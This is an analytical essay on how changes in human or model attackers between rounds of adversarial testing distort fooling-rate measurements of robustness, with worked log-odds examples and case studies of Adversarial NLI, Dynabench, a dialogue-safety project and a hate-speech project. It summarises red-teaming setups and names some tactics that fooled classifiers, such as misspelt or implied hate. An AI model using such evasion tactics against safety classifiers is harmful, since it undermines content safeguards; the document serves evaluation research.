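# How changes in the attackers distort measurements of robustness gains

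## What a fooling rate measures and what changes between rounds

In adversarial testing, people or other models try to make a machine-learning model fail, for example by getting it to misread a sentence, obey an instruction planted in a web page, or give advice its developer has ruled out. Papers also call these attackers annotators, breakers or red teamers. The usual measure of their success is the fooling rate, the share of attempts that make the model fail, also called the model error rate or attack success rate. Developers often retrain the model on the failures and repeat the test, and if the rate has fallen, they conclude that the model has become harder to break. They may well be right, but the attackers can also change between rounds, and that changes the rate just as a change in the model does.

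### The cycle of attack and retraining

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) ran the cycle on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. A worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace reads a passage, receives a target label such as "definitely incorrect", and writes a statement that fits the label but that the model will get wrong. The worker immediately sees the probability the model gives each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to a limit. If it is wrong, two other people check the worker's label, and a third breaks any tie. One passage defined melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand fighting, in contrast to ranged ones. A worker who had to contradict it wrote that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand fighting, and the model classified the statement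 as following from the passage. Two of the three checkers agreed with the worker, so the example counted as a genuine failure.

The researchers then train a new model on the collected examples and older data, and workers start attacking the new model. Each pass through this cycle is called a round.

A worker can "fool" a model simply by mislabelling a sentence, so *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) counts only the errors that other people confirm. It defines the verified fooling rate as the number of these errors divided by the number of examples written. Dynabench is an open web platform for running rounds of this kind. Its designers wanted a new measure because models were saturating fixed test sets within a year or so while still failing on simple examples outside them. People who attack a live model can target whatever weaknesses it has, so a stronger model should err less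 often. Kiela and colleagues call the resulting error rate "a concrete metric". Nie and colleagues interpret their own error rate the same way, on the stated assumption that annotator quality and passage difficulty stay constant.

It is still standard to read a lower fooling rate as a gain in robustness. *IH-Challenge* (2026) introduces a dataset for training models to put a developer's instructions above a user's. It reports that human attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and on 11.7% against a version trained on the dataset. The same group of 127 workers attacked both versions, so this comparison is much safer than one between rounds held months apart.

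Some developers now automate the whole cycle. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains an attacking model against a varied population of defending models. The attacker earns rewards for a valid break, and the defenders earn them for resisting it and finishing their task. Both sides update together, so the success rate during training reflects changes in both and never compares a new defender with an old attacker.

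A fooling rate depends on both the model and its attackers. *Models in the Loop* (2021), a study of software that helps annotators write questions, uses the verified fooling rate to measure how effective the annotators are, rather than the model, and counts a higher rate as better. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to produce a much higher error rate than crowdworkers had. In scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human contestants did. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a success rate estimates a probability that has no definite value until one has fixed the system, the attack goals, the criterion of success, and the conditions of the attack, including the attackers' resources.

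### Ability minus resistance

A simple formula keeps the two parties apart. The odds of a break are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, a chance of 30% about −0.85, and a chance of 10% about −2.2. The formula is

log-odds of a break = attacker ability − model resistance

or, as a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − resistance)). Resistance means how hard a model is to break for an attacker of given ability and budget. When ability equals resistance, the attacker succeeds half the time.

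The Danish statistician Georg Rasch proposed this model for school tests, with pupils in place of attackers and questions in place of models. *CWE-bench* (2026) fits it to AI agents working on 250 security tasks. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted chance of success is 77% for the top tier of agents, 61% for the middle and 42% for the lower. To give a sense of scale, neighbouring tiers are about three quarters of a unit apart in log-odds. The fit can place agents and tasks on one scale because every agent attempted every task, but in successive rounds of attack, not every attacker faces every model.

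How well does the formula suit attacks on language models? Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model. They converted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, into log-odds, took the difference between attacker and target as the capability gap, and fitted the log-odds of a successful attack as a straight line in that gap, one line per target. On the median line an attacker that matches its target breaks about 31% of the requests, and an attacker one unit weaker about 7%. (A request counts as broken if any of up to 25 tries succeeds.)

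The general shape holds up, with two qualifications. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than expected from their test scores, so general capability is only a stand-in for resistance, which has to be estimated from attack data. The better attack methods also both shifted the curve and made it steeper, but the simple formula allows only a shift. Describing each attacker and each model with one number is an approximation, but it is good enough to show what goes wrong between rounds.

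If attackers have ability 0 and a model has resistance 0.85, the log-odds are −0.85 and the fooling rate is about 30%. Suppose retraining raises the model's resistance by 1, to 1.85, while practice over the same weeks raises the attackers' ability by 1. The difference is still −0.85, so the rate is still about 30%. A developer comparing the two rates would see no progress, because the attackers' practice hid the model's improvement. An attacker whose ability had stayed at 0 would now succeed only about 14% of the time, less than half as often as before.

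### What can change on the attackers' side

**Learning** raises the fooling rate. I use "learning" to mean only that the same person gets better at fooling the model through practice, feedback, advice or shared tricks.

Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) recorded their own improvement as attackers in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. They wrote 100 questions against an unchanging reading-comprehension model. In the sessions where one annotator worked alone, the share of questions that fooled the model rose from 0 to 44%, then 50%, then 61%. They had noticed, among other things, that the model preferred short answers, so they began asking for the "full location" of a story where the model would give only half of it. The four percentages are based on only 43 questions, and the researchers warn against strong conclusions. Still, the step from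 44% to 61% is a rise of about 0.7 in log-odds, so the full unit in the example above is not unrealistic. *Learning from the Worst* (2020), a hate-speech project, also reports growing skill among its annotators, and notes that the falling model error rate may therefore understate how much the models improved.

A **change of strategy** can raise or lower the fooling rate. The rate rises when attackers repeat what works and drop what fails, and it falls when they reuse a favourite trick that the model has since learned to resist. Experimenting also lowers it for a while. Attackers can change strategy even when the model stays the same. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, in one run against a defender that also kept training and in another against a frozen one. After twelve updates, the attacks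 on the frozen defender had only about half of their original variety, measured by the distance in meaning between attacks with the same goal, while those on the changing defender kept 89%. Attacks close to earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks close to earlier failures, which partly explains the loss of variety. Each condition had only one run, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Kiela and colleagues raise a related worry that human annotators may focus so much on one weakness that improved models forget what they learned in earlier rounds. The latest fooling rate can then fall even though an old weakness has returned.

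**Turnover**, people leaving and joining between rounds, can also raise or lower the average skill of the attacker pool, depending on who leaves, even if nobody learns anything. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) kept one model unchanged for 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Its fooling rate still varied somewhat from round to round, which they attributed to different workers having different fooling rates.

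Suppose that skilled attackers break a certain model on 50% of attempts and novices on 10%. In the first round each group makes half of the attempts, so the fooling rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. By the second round some of the skilled attackers have left, and those who remain make only a fifth of the attempts. The rate is now 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. It has dropped by two fifths, though the model has not changed. The rate would also drop if nobody left but the novices submitted more attempts.

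A pool's fooling rate is the average of its members' rates, which differs from the rate of its average member in log-odds. In the first round, the skilled attackers are at 0 in log-odds and the novices are at −2.2, so the average attacker is at −1.1. That corresponds to a rate of 25%, while the pool's fooling rate is 30%.

The last kind of change is in **budgets, rewards and rules**. More time, better tools and more feedback generally help the attacker. In the GPT-Red experiments, success rose with the number of times the attacker could query the defender, and rose faster when the attacker could refine one attack in sequence instead of making independent tries. Higher pay should also help if it makes attackers try harder. Nie and colleagues raised payments as their rounds got harder, and also raised the limit on tries.

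Allowing attackers more tries can raise or lower the rate, depending on the denominator. If the rate is the share of *goals* that attackers reach, more tries raise it. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They chose 392 because a published comparison had allowed one attack method that many sampled responses per request and its rival only one. If the rate is the share of *attempts* that succeed, more tries can lower it. Suppose that half of the passages in a task can be broken on 50% of tries and half on 5%, and that attackers stop at the first success. With a limit of five tries, they break 60% of the passages, and 18% of their attempts succeed. With a limit of ten, they break 70% of the passages, but 14% of their attempts succeed, because most of the extra tries go to the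 harder passages.

Scoring rules can change the fooling rate even when nobody behaves differently. The platform that Romero Diaz and colleagues used counted an answer as correct if its words overlapped enough with the annotator's answer. They fooled the model on 47 of 100 questions under that rule, but they judged that it had missed ten real failures and counted two false ones, which would bring the total to 55.

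### Four cells, two of them empty

Two models and two states of the attacker pool make four possible pairings. With the numbers from the practising attackers, the table looks like this:

| | Early attackers (ability 0) | Late attackers (ability 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model (resistance 0.85)** | 30% (round 1) | 54% (no data) |
| **New model (resistance 1.85)** | 14% (no data) | 30% (round 2) |

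In successive rounds, early attackers face the old model and late attackers face the new one. Isolating the change in the model requires testing both models against the same attackers, and isolating the change in the attackers requires testing both groups against the same model. The rounds allow neither comparison because early attackers never face the new model and late attackers never face the old one.

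Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. Two rounds involve two abilities and two resistances. Only differences between them matter, so one of the four can serve as the zero point, which leaves three unknowns and two observed rates. Adding rounds widens the gap, since ten rounds have 19 unknowns and ten rates. A larger crowd of attackers doesn't help either, because it only makes the estimates in the diagonal cells more precise.

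By the formula, the gain in resistance equals the gain in the attackers' ability minus the change in the log-odds of a break, so any estimate of it depends on an assumption about the attackers. A fall in the fooling rate from 30% to 18% is a drop of 0.67 in log-odds. If the attackers' ability stayed constant, resistance rose by 0.67. If they improved by 0.7, about as much as the lone annotator between the second and fourth sessions, resistance rose by nearly 1.4. If they weakened by 0.67, the model did not improve. The two rates alone cannot distinguish these cases. But if one can be confident that the attackers got no worse, and that budgets and rules did not tighten, then 0.67 is a lower bound on the gain. A flat or rising rate does not similarly show that resistance failed to grow, because the attackers may have improved.

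Data from one of the empty cells can replace the assumption. Under the formula, one extra cell is enough because it supplies the missing third observation. Tava's experiment includes one by design. The attacker trains against the current defender, but after every update Tava also scores a batch of the attacker's new attacks, 208 in all, against the original untrained defender. This fills the cell for late attackers and the old model, where any rise in success must come from the attacker's side. Filling that cell with human attackers requires someone to keep the old model running and persuade people to keep attacking it.

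Even a full table does not yield one unique split in percentage points. In the table above, the new model cuts the early attackers' rate by 16 points (30% to 14%) and the late attackers' rate by 24 (54% to 30%). In log-odds both cuts are exactly 1, so here the disagreement comes from the percentage scale. It goes deeper when a new model resists some attackers better than others. Return to the skilled attackers and the novices, and let retraining cut the skilled attackers' success from 50% to 30% while the novices stay at 10%:

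| | Early pool (half skilled) | Late pool (one fifth skilled) |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 30% | 18% |
| **New model** | 20% | 14% |

The observed fooling rate falls 16 points, from 30% to 14%. If the early pool is the reference, the change in the model accounts for 10 of those points (30% to 20%) and turnover accounts for the other 6. If the late pool is the reference, the change in the model accounts for only 4 (18% to 14%) and turnover for 12.

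Demographers have long faced the same problem when comparing death rates between populations that differ in both age structure and mortality at each age. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace the standard method to the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa, who in 1955 split such a difference by averaging over the two possible references. Here, that would attribute 7 points to the model and 9 to turnover. She also gave a three-part version, which here would attribute 10 points to the model and 12 to turnover, then subtract an overlap of 6 because the skilled attackers whom the new model resists better are also the ones who left.

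The average is a convention, and a developer may have reason to prefer another reference. The retraining lowers the fooling rate by 20 points if the attackers who matter after release are all skilled, and not at all if they are all novices.

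## Adversarial NLI: three rounds in which the rules also changed

The verified fooling rate in Adversarial NLI fell by more than half between the first and second rounds. The researchers had retrained the model on the first round's attacks, but they had also switched to a stronger underlying model, doubled the attackers' number of tries and raised their pay. The fall therefore has several possible causes.

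All three rounds used the task of natural language inference, which Meta AI (2020) illustrated with an example when it announced the dataset. Given "Socrates is a man, and men are mortal", the statement "Socrates is mortal" follows, "Socrates is immortal" contradicts it, and "Socrates is a philosopher" neither follows nor contradicts it. Meta AI treated how hard a system is to fool as a direct sign of how well it understands language.

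Nie and colleagues reported these results and conditions:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3, all passages | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified fooling rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Unverified fooling rate | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
| Mean tries per verified failure | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Mean seconds per verified failure | 199 | 355 | 284 | 337 |
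| Examples collected | 18,946 | 47,460 | 102,859 | 20,320 |
| Model under attack | one BERT | several RoBERTas | several RoBERTas | several RoBERTas |
| Limit on tries | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The unverified rate also includes model errors that other people did not confirm. The fall from 18.33% to 8.07% is 0.94 in log-odds. The lone annotator who practised against an unchanging model gained about 0.7 in two sessions, so changes in the attackers alone can produce a shift nearly as large.

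According to Nie and colleagues, a lower rate means a better model "assuming constant annotator quality and context-difficulty". Passage difficulty clearly changed in round 3, and there is little evidence on whether the quality of the writers stayed constant. The condition also leaves out the rules. Allowing more tries or switching from one model to several can lower the rate, while higher pay probably raises it.

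### More tries, lower rate

In the earlier example of the limit on tries, writers fool the model on 50% of tries for half of the passages and on 5% of tries for the other half, and they stop at the first success. Working through these numbers shows why the rate falls.

With a limit of five tries, they break 97% of the easy passages and 23% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. They make an average of 1.9 tries on each easy passage and 4.5 on each hard one, or 3.2 overall. Dividing the overall share of passages broken by the average number of tries gives a success rate of about 18.5% per try.

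With a limit of ten tries, the writers break almost all of the easy passages and 40% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. The easy passages still take about 2 tries each, but the hard ones now take 8, so the average is 5.0 tries and the success rate per try is 14%. That rate is a quarter lower than before, even though the model and the writers' skill are the same and the writers have broken more passages.

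The average number of tries rose from 3.2 to 5.0 for the same reason. Nie and colleagues cite the increases in tries and time as further evidence that the rounds became harder, but a higher limit on tries can produce both. The success rate on *first* tries is a safer measure. In the example, it is 27.5% under either limit, unless writers take less care when they know they have nine more chances.

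These percentages are invented, though they happen to start close to the real 18.33%, and they illustrate a mechanism without estimating its size in the real data. The effect may have been small, judging by the published counts. Multiplying the number of examples by the unverified rate gives about 2.7 apparent failures per passage in round 1, 2.9 in round 2 and 3.0 in round 3. Each passage could come with any of three target labels, so one possible explanation is that the researchers kept giving out each combination of passage and label until somebody fooled the model. A low limit would then have passed the hard combinations on to another worker without removing them from the count. This is a guess, because the paper does not describe such a procedure.

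The rules also changed in round 2, when writers began to face several models instead of one. For each try, software picked a model at random from a set that differed only in the random seed used in training. This was meant to keep writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model. It also made weaknesses harder to find, because different models could judge consecutive tries.

This too may have made the writers' task only a little harder. RoBERTa models trained on the same data as the round-2 and round-3 targets get only 19.3% and 20.4% of those rounds' test items right, well below the 33% expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers had found weaknesses common to the whole class of models.

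### A stronger model to begin with

Even if the writers and the rules had stayed the same, the fall between rounds 1 and 2 would not measure the benefit of retraining on attacks. The round-1 model was BERT, trained on two older datasets for the same task. The round-2 models were RoBERTa models, a stronger type than BERT, trained on those two datasets, the round-1 examples and FEVER, a collection of claims paired with evidence.

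Any model can be tested on the stored attacks in the round-1 test set, so the results give a rough idea of what each change contributed. The original BERT gets every item wrong because the researchers selected only items that fooled it. RoBERTa gets 47.6% right after training on the two older datasets alone. Adding FEVER raises this to 54.0%, and adding the round-1 training examples raises it to 68.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the model had trained on any round-1 examples.

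That comparison exaggerates RoBERTa's advantage because the writers were trying to fool BERT, and a model looks stronger on stored attacks that were written against a different model. In rounds 2 and 3 the writers targeted RoBERTa, and BERT scores higher. With the same older training data, BERT gets 28.9% and 28.8% of the items right, and RoBERTa gets 25.4% and 22.1%.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) ran recent language models on the same test sets. Averaged over the three rounds, Qwen3.8-27B got 75.2% right with no examples of the task in its prompt. Grok 4.7 got 77.9% on a smaller sample, while the RoBERTa that Nie and colleagues had trained on all three rounds got 56.1%. The newer models resist these old attacks better, but the people who wrote the attacks in 2019 could not probe them, so the scores don't measure how often people could fool these models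 now.

### New passages

In round 3 the researchers added passages from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to instructions and an older inference dataset. The overall rate rose slightly, from 8.07% to 8.60%, but on Wikipedia passages it fell to 6.92%. The published counts imply a rate of about 9.0% on the other passages. The likelier explanation for the overall rise is that the new passages gave writers more to work with, although the overall rate alone would suggest that the round-3 models were slightly easier to fool than their predecessors.

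The Wikipedia figures for rounds 2 and 3 are the cleanest comparison in the project, because the limit on tries, the type of model, the random choice among several models and the source of the passages all stayed the same. The rate fell by about a seventh, or 0.17 in log-odds, far less than between rounds 1 and 2. Pay and the writers may still have differed. With tens of thousands of examples, the difference looks too large for chance, but that calculation treats every example as independent. A few productive writers joining or leaving could move the rate by a percentage point.

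The two measures of effort moved in opposite directions between rounds 2 and 3. Mean tries on Wikipedia passages rose from 6.4 to 7.4, while mean time fell from 355 seconds to 337. Dividing mean time by mean tries gives roughly 59 seconds per try in round 1, 56 in round 2 and 46 on the Wikipedia passages of round 3. Either practice or haste could explain the faster work.

A change in the passages can also look like a change in the writers' strategy. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist spent several hundred hours sorting 3,200 verified failures by the kind of reasoning they required. Numbers, mostly dates and ages, played a part in 40.8% of them in round 1, 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3. The paper describes a process that could plausibly produce such a decline. Writers converge on whatever fools the model,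 retraining fixes that weakness, and the trick then works less often.

But the passages account for much, perhaps all, of the drop. Numbers mattered in 39.7% of the failures on Wikipedia passages, whose opening lines are full of dates, compared with 17.2% on news, 10.5% on instructions and 3.5% on fiction. The Wikipedia figure appears to pool all three rounds. If it does, subtracting the first two rounds implies that about 40% of the 200 Wikipedia failures from round 3 still involved numbers, about the same share as in round 1. The small decline between rounds 1 and 2 could be due to chance.

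Between rounds 1 and 2, the source of passages stayed the same, but the share of failures that involved basics such as negation, comparison or word meaning rose from 31.4% to 41.2%. These are shares of successful attacks, so we cannot tell from them whether writers tried such sentences more often or succeeded with them at a higher rate.

### Writers kept out of the training data

Nie and colleagues report fooling rates by round rather than by writer, so readers cannot tell whether individual writers improved or whether the pool of writers changed. The people who checked the examples agreed with the writers at a nearly constant rate (86.1%, 84.6% and 83.9% in the three rounds), which suggests that the standard for a genuine failure held steady. This rate does not measure how good the writers were at fooling models.

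Unconfirmed failures fell from 11.4% of all examples in round 1 to 8.5% in round 2. Checkers confirmed a smaller share of the apparent failures in round 2 (49%, down from 62%) because genuine failures fell faster than mistaken ones, so the lower rate does not show that care declined. Two years later, Kiela and colleagues still listed the effects of annotator expertise among the questions their platform could help investigate.

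The project did control for another problem with writers, which is that a model can learn the habits of the people who wrote its training data and then do well on test examples written by the same people. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) demonstrated this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* by testing BERT on examples from people whose work it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions written by only 84 people, accuracy was up to 23 percentage points lower than on a random split of the same size.

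To test whether the unseen writers had just written harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of one writer's examples into the training set, keeping its size constant, and tested the model on the rest of that writer's examples. If difficulty were the explanation, training on some of the writer's examples should barely help. It raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and a second question-answering dataset, but made almost no difference on MNLI, one of the two older datasets used to train BERT in round 1. MNLI had 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, and its writers shared the work more evenly.

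With this in mind, Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test set. These people were held-out attackers, meaning that none of their examples went into training. The comparison below is between RoBERTa trained on the older datasets and FEVER, and RoBERTa trained on all of that plus the three adversarial rounds:

| RoBERTa's accuracy | Whole test set | Held-out writers' examples |
|---|---|---|
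| Without adversarial data | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| With all three rounds | 53.7% | 49.7% |
| Gain | 20.9 points | 16.0 points |

The model gained 16 points on the held-out writers' examples in the right-hand column, where it would have gained nothing if it had learned only the habits of particular writers. That is about three quarters of its gain on the whole set, so most of what it learned carries over to other people. Nie and colleagues call the remaining difference negligible, which is a little generous, since BERT and XLNet, a third type of model, also do worse on the held-out writers after the same training, by 5.1 and 3.1 points. The whole test set includes the held-out examples, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar writers must be somewhat wider than these figures, but fitting particular writers still explains only a minor part of the improvement.

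The same figures do not control for attacker learning. That would require fresh attackers, meaning people with no earlier practice against the models being compared, and the reserved writers do not fit that description. They did the same job as the other writers and saw the model's probabilities after each try. Nothing in the design stopped them from returning each round and improving with practice. Keeping their sentences out of the training data prevents the model from learning about them, but it does not stop them from learning how to fool the model.

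The accuracies also come from stored sentences, so nobody in this comparison was trying to fool the fully trained RoBERTa. A fooling rate for the reserved writers in each round would have been more informative, because it would show how the models fared against people whose style they had no chance to learn. Even that rate would reflect both the models' improvement and the writers' practice.

### When an attack has to fool two models

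A project can also change what counts as a success. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to detect offensive messages, then asked crowdworkers to write messages that they themselves considered offensive but the system would mark as safe. Each game offered five points, with two tries for each point.

In round 1, workers faced a single classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In later rounds, a message counted only if it fooled both the original classifier and the newest retrained one. The average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then to 1.6. In a fourth round, workers had to continue a conversation instead of writing a standalone message, and the score rose to 2.89.

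Requiring both models to fail can't raise the score, and how much it lowers it depends on how much the models' weaknesses overlap. Suppose 60% of messages fool one model and 40% fool the other. If the failures are unrelated, only 24% of messages fool both. If every message that fools the tougher model also fools the weaker one, 40% fool both, the same rate as against the tougher model alone.

An appendix gives both classifiers' verdicts, from which one can work out how many messages fooled each of them:

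| Share of messages that fooled | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Conversation round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers (only one in round 1) | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| The newest classifier | 74.3% | 31.7% | 19.1% | 78.2% |
| The original classifier | 74.3% | 75.8% | 83.2% | 94.5% |

The stricter rule caused almost none of the fall in scores here, because in rounds 2 and 3 fewer than 1% of all messages fooled the newest classifier but not the original one. Readers can learn this only from the appendix.

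In the conversation round, the change of task helped the attackers. The newest classifier had trained on one more round of attacks than its predecessor, but workers found it easier to fool. Context let them offend by implication. For example, one worker told a keen reader that reading the menu doesn't count, which is harmless on its own. The size of the effect is uncertain because the published figures for this round are inconsistent. If 76.8% of messages fool both classifiers, two tries per point should produce an average score of about 4.7, not the reported 2.89. The same calculation comes within about 0.1 of the reported score in each of the other three rounds.

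The bottom row of the table is the most useful for separating changes in the attackers from changes in the models, because it shows an old model facing later attackers. Successive rounds normally leave that cell of the four-cell table empty. The original classifier never changed, and the share of messages that fooled it rose from 74.3% to 83.2% by round 3. The workers had not become worse at fooling it, so weaker attackers do not explain the falling scores.

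The row also gives a second estimate of the gain in resistance. Between rounds 1 and 3, the rate against the newest classifier fell by 2.5 in log-odds. On the round-3 messages alone, the rates against the original and newest classifiers differ by 3.0 in log-odds. By the formula, the comparison between rounds understates the improvement by about 0.5 because the attacks had become stronger.

However, stronger attacks do not necessarily mean more skilled attackers. In round 3, the workers also had to fool a better classifier, which forced them to write subtler messages, and subtler messages are more likely to fool the original classifier too. A separate group that only had to fool the original classifier might have written cruder messages, and that classifier might have caught more of them.

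## A hate-speech project whose annotators grew more skilled

The dialogue-safety project left open whether its workers had become more skilled. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar project on hate speech and argues that its annotators did become more skilled, so the falling fooling rate understates the models' progress. That is plausible, but so many other things changed between rounds that the project's results cannot confirm it.

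Starting in September 2020, trained annotators wrote short texts on the Dynabench platform, some hateful and some harmless, and tried to make a model misclassify them. Ten people worked for 12 weeks, and ten more joined for the last four. Each of the four rounds produced about 10,000 entries. The first model was a RoBERTa trained on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets, and the researchers retrained it after each round. The annotators met daily and shared a messaging platform, so they could quickly share any tricks they found.

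| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Score of the untouched first model on that round's test entries (out of 100) | 44.84 | 54.42 | 66.07 | 60.91 |

In log-odds, the fooling rate fell by 0.84, then by 0.30, then hardly at all.

### Which way each change pushed the rate

Vidgen and colleagues point out that in round 1 many annotators were still learning and had no advice on how to fool the model. Over the following weeks their understanding of hate and of the model's weaknesses grew "substantially". If that had been the only change on the attackers' side, the conclusion would follow directly from the formula. But the researchers do not report how often each annotator succeeded in each round, and nobody attacked the same model in two rounds. Several other conditions also changed:

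| Change | When | Likely effect on the fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice and shared tricks | Throughout | Raises it |
| Advice on the model's weaknesses | Round 2 | Raises it |
| Half of the entries written without live feedback | From round 2 | Lowers it |
| Ban on templates | From round 3 | Lowers it |
| Entries based on real online posts | From round 3 | Probably raises it |
| Ten new annotators | Last four weeks | Probably lowers it |

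The advice was a list of tactics drawn from earlier research, and the first version of the paper gives success rates for the most common ones. For harmless texts, the choice of tactic mattered a lot. Those written with no particular tactic fooled the model only 5% of the time, compared with 55% for harmless swearing and 70% for counter-speech, in which somebody objects to a hateful remark. The advice looks less valuable for hateful texts. Those with no tactic succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 58% for hate phrased in positive words and 20% for hate with misspelt words. The model apparently tended to label texts harmless, so it often missed plain hate.

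A template is a sentence that an annotator reuses with different group names. Annotators told the researchers that they used templates partly to cover many groups and partly to raise their success rate. With a template that works, one weakness counts many times, so banning templates lowers the rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose that a fifth of the entries in round 2 were copies that worked 60% of the time, and the rest worked 27.8% of the time. The overall rate would be 34.2%, almost exactly the real figure for round 2, and removing the copies would lower it to the real figure for round 3. I made up the share of copies and their success rate, but both are plausible.

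Using real posts as inspiration made entries longer and subtler. In the first version of the paper, average length rose from 73 characters to 205, and a larger share of entries expressed hate only by implication. Long hateful texts had already been among the best tactics in round 2, with a success rate of 75%. The people checking the apparent failures also agreed less often, so some may have been borderline cases rather than clear mistakes by the model.

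The template ban and the entries without live feedback weakened the attack, and the newcomers may have too. Resistance may therefore have increased by less than the fooling rate fell.

### The half written without live feedback

From round 2 onwards, annotators wrote only half of the entries by trial and error against the model. For the other half, they changed an existing entry as little as possible to reverse its correct label, for example by replacing "black people" with "the local council" as the target of a complaint. They made these changes offline and did not find out whether the model got the new text wrong.

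The first version of the paper, which has three rounds of live attack instead of four, reports accuracy separately for the two halves. Each figure is the share of development-set entries, set aside for tuning, that a model classified correctly. A dash marks a round whose data was used to train the model.

| | Round 1, live | Round 2, live | Round 2, rewritten | Round 3, live | Round 3, rewritten |
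|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model (retrained copies) | 43% | 40% | 78% | 54% | 70% |
| Second model | – | 52% | 74% | 71% | 60% |
| Third model | – | – | – | 70% | 78% |

The second and third models both did much better on rewritten entries than on the live entries aimed at them. This matters because the fooling rates in the final version of the paper seem to combine the two kinds of entry. In round 3, according to the first version, 35.8% of live entries fooled the third model, and the table implies that it got about 22% of the rewritten ones wrong. Weighting the two equally gives 29%, close to the 27.8% in the final version.

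The same arithmetic casts doubt on the largest fall in the series, which came in round 2. In that round, 55.7% of live entries and about 26% of rewritten ones fooled the second model, an average of 41%. Round 1 had no rewritten entries, so as much as 14 points of the 20-point fall from 54.7% to 34.3% could come from adding an easier kind of entry, with no change in the live rate.

I would not rely heavily on this, because the two versions give different fooling rates for round 1. The first version gives 72.1%, which would mean the rate for live entries fell steadily, to 55.7% and then 35.8%. The second version's lower figure fits better with the first model's 43% accuracy on that round. The two versions also seem to divide the later data differently.

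### Attacks aimed at one model

The unchanged first model's score rose from 44.84 in round 1 to 66.07 in round 3, then fell to 60.91. If later attacks were simply harder, the model should have done worse on them than on the first round.

The rewritten entries explain part of the rise. On live entries alone, copies of the first model got 43%, 40% and 54% right in the three rounds of the earlier version. The 40% mildly supports Vidgen and colleagues, because the round-2 attacks were slightly harder for this model than the attacks written against it, even though the annotators were now targeting its successor. The 54% is evidence against their view, possibly because of the switch to real posts, which probably resemble the 11 datasets the first model had learned from.

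The other reason is that annotators write their attacks against a particular model, which also inflated RoBERTa's score on the attacks written against BERT in Adversarial NLI. Even a worse model will correctly classify some of the texts that another model gets wrong. An annotator can therefore become very good at fooling the third model while writing texts that the first model classifies correctly.

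Round 3 in the table above shows how large this effect can be. On the live half of the entries, which annotators aimed at the third model, the second model scored 71% and the third 70%, so these entries alone would suggest that retraining had achieved nothing. On the rewritten half, which nobody had tested against a model, the third model scored 78% and the second 60%. Part of that lead must come from the third model's training, which included rewritten entries from round 2 that the second model had never seen.

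Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied targeting on a larger scale, with a computer program in place of the human attackers. They used four ordinary test sets and 18 language models. For each model, the program trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the examples, then removed every example that these classifiers usually got right. The remaining examples were difficult for that model in particular. All models tended to score lower on them, but a model built on the same base as the one used for filtering lost the most. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. They found signs of the same handicap on two test sets that people had written against a live model, including Adversarial NLI, but caution that two sets are too few for strong conclusions.

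With this in mind, consider the last step of the hate-speech project, where the fooling rate went from 27.8% to 27.7%. In the final version of the paper, the third and fourth models score as follows:

| | Round 3 test entries | Round 4 test entries |
|---|---|---|
| Third model | 76.97 | 74.83 |
| Fourth model | 75.89 | 75.97 |

The fourth model scored a point lower than its predecessor on the round-3 entries, even though annotators had aimed those entries at the predecessor and the fourth model had trained on others from the same round. It scored a point higher on the round-4 entries, which were aimed at it. These differences are tiny, so the simplest explanation for the flat fooling rate is that the model barely changed.

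That suggests any hidden gain in skill during this step was small. If the annotators had improved by 0.7 in log-odds, as the single annotator in the reading-comprehension study did in two sessions, an unchanged model's fooling rate would have risen from 27.8% to about 44%. Either the annotators had stopped improving by then, or some other change offset the improvement.

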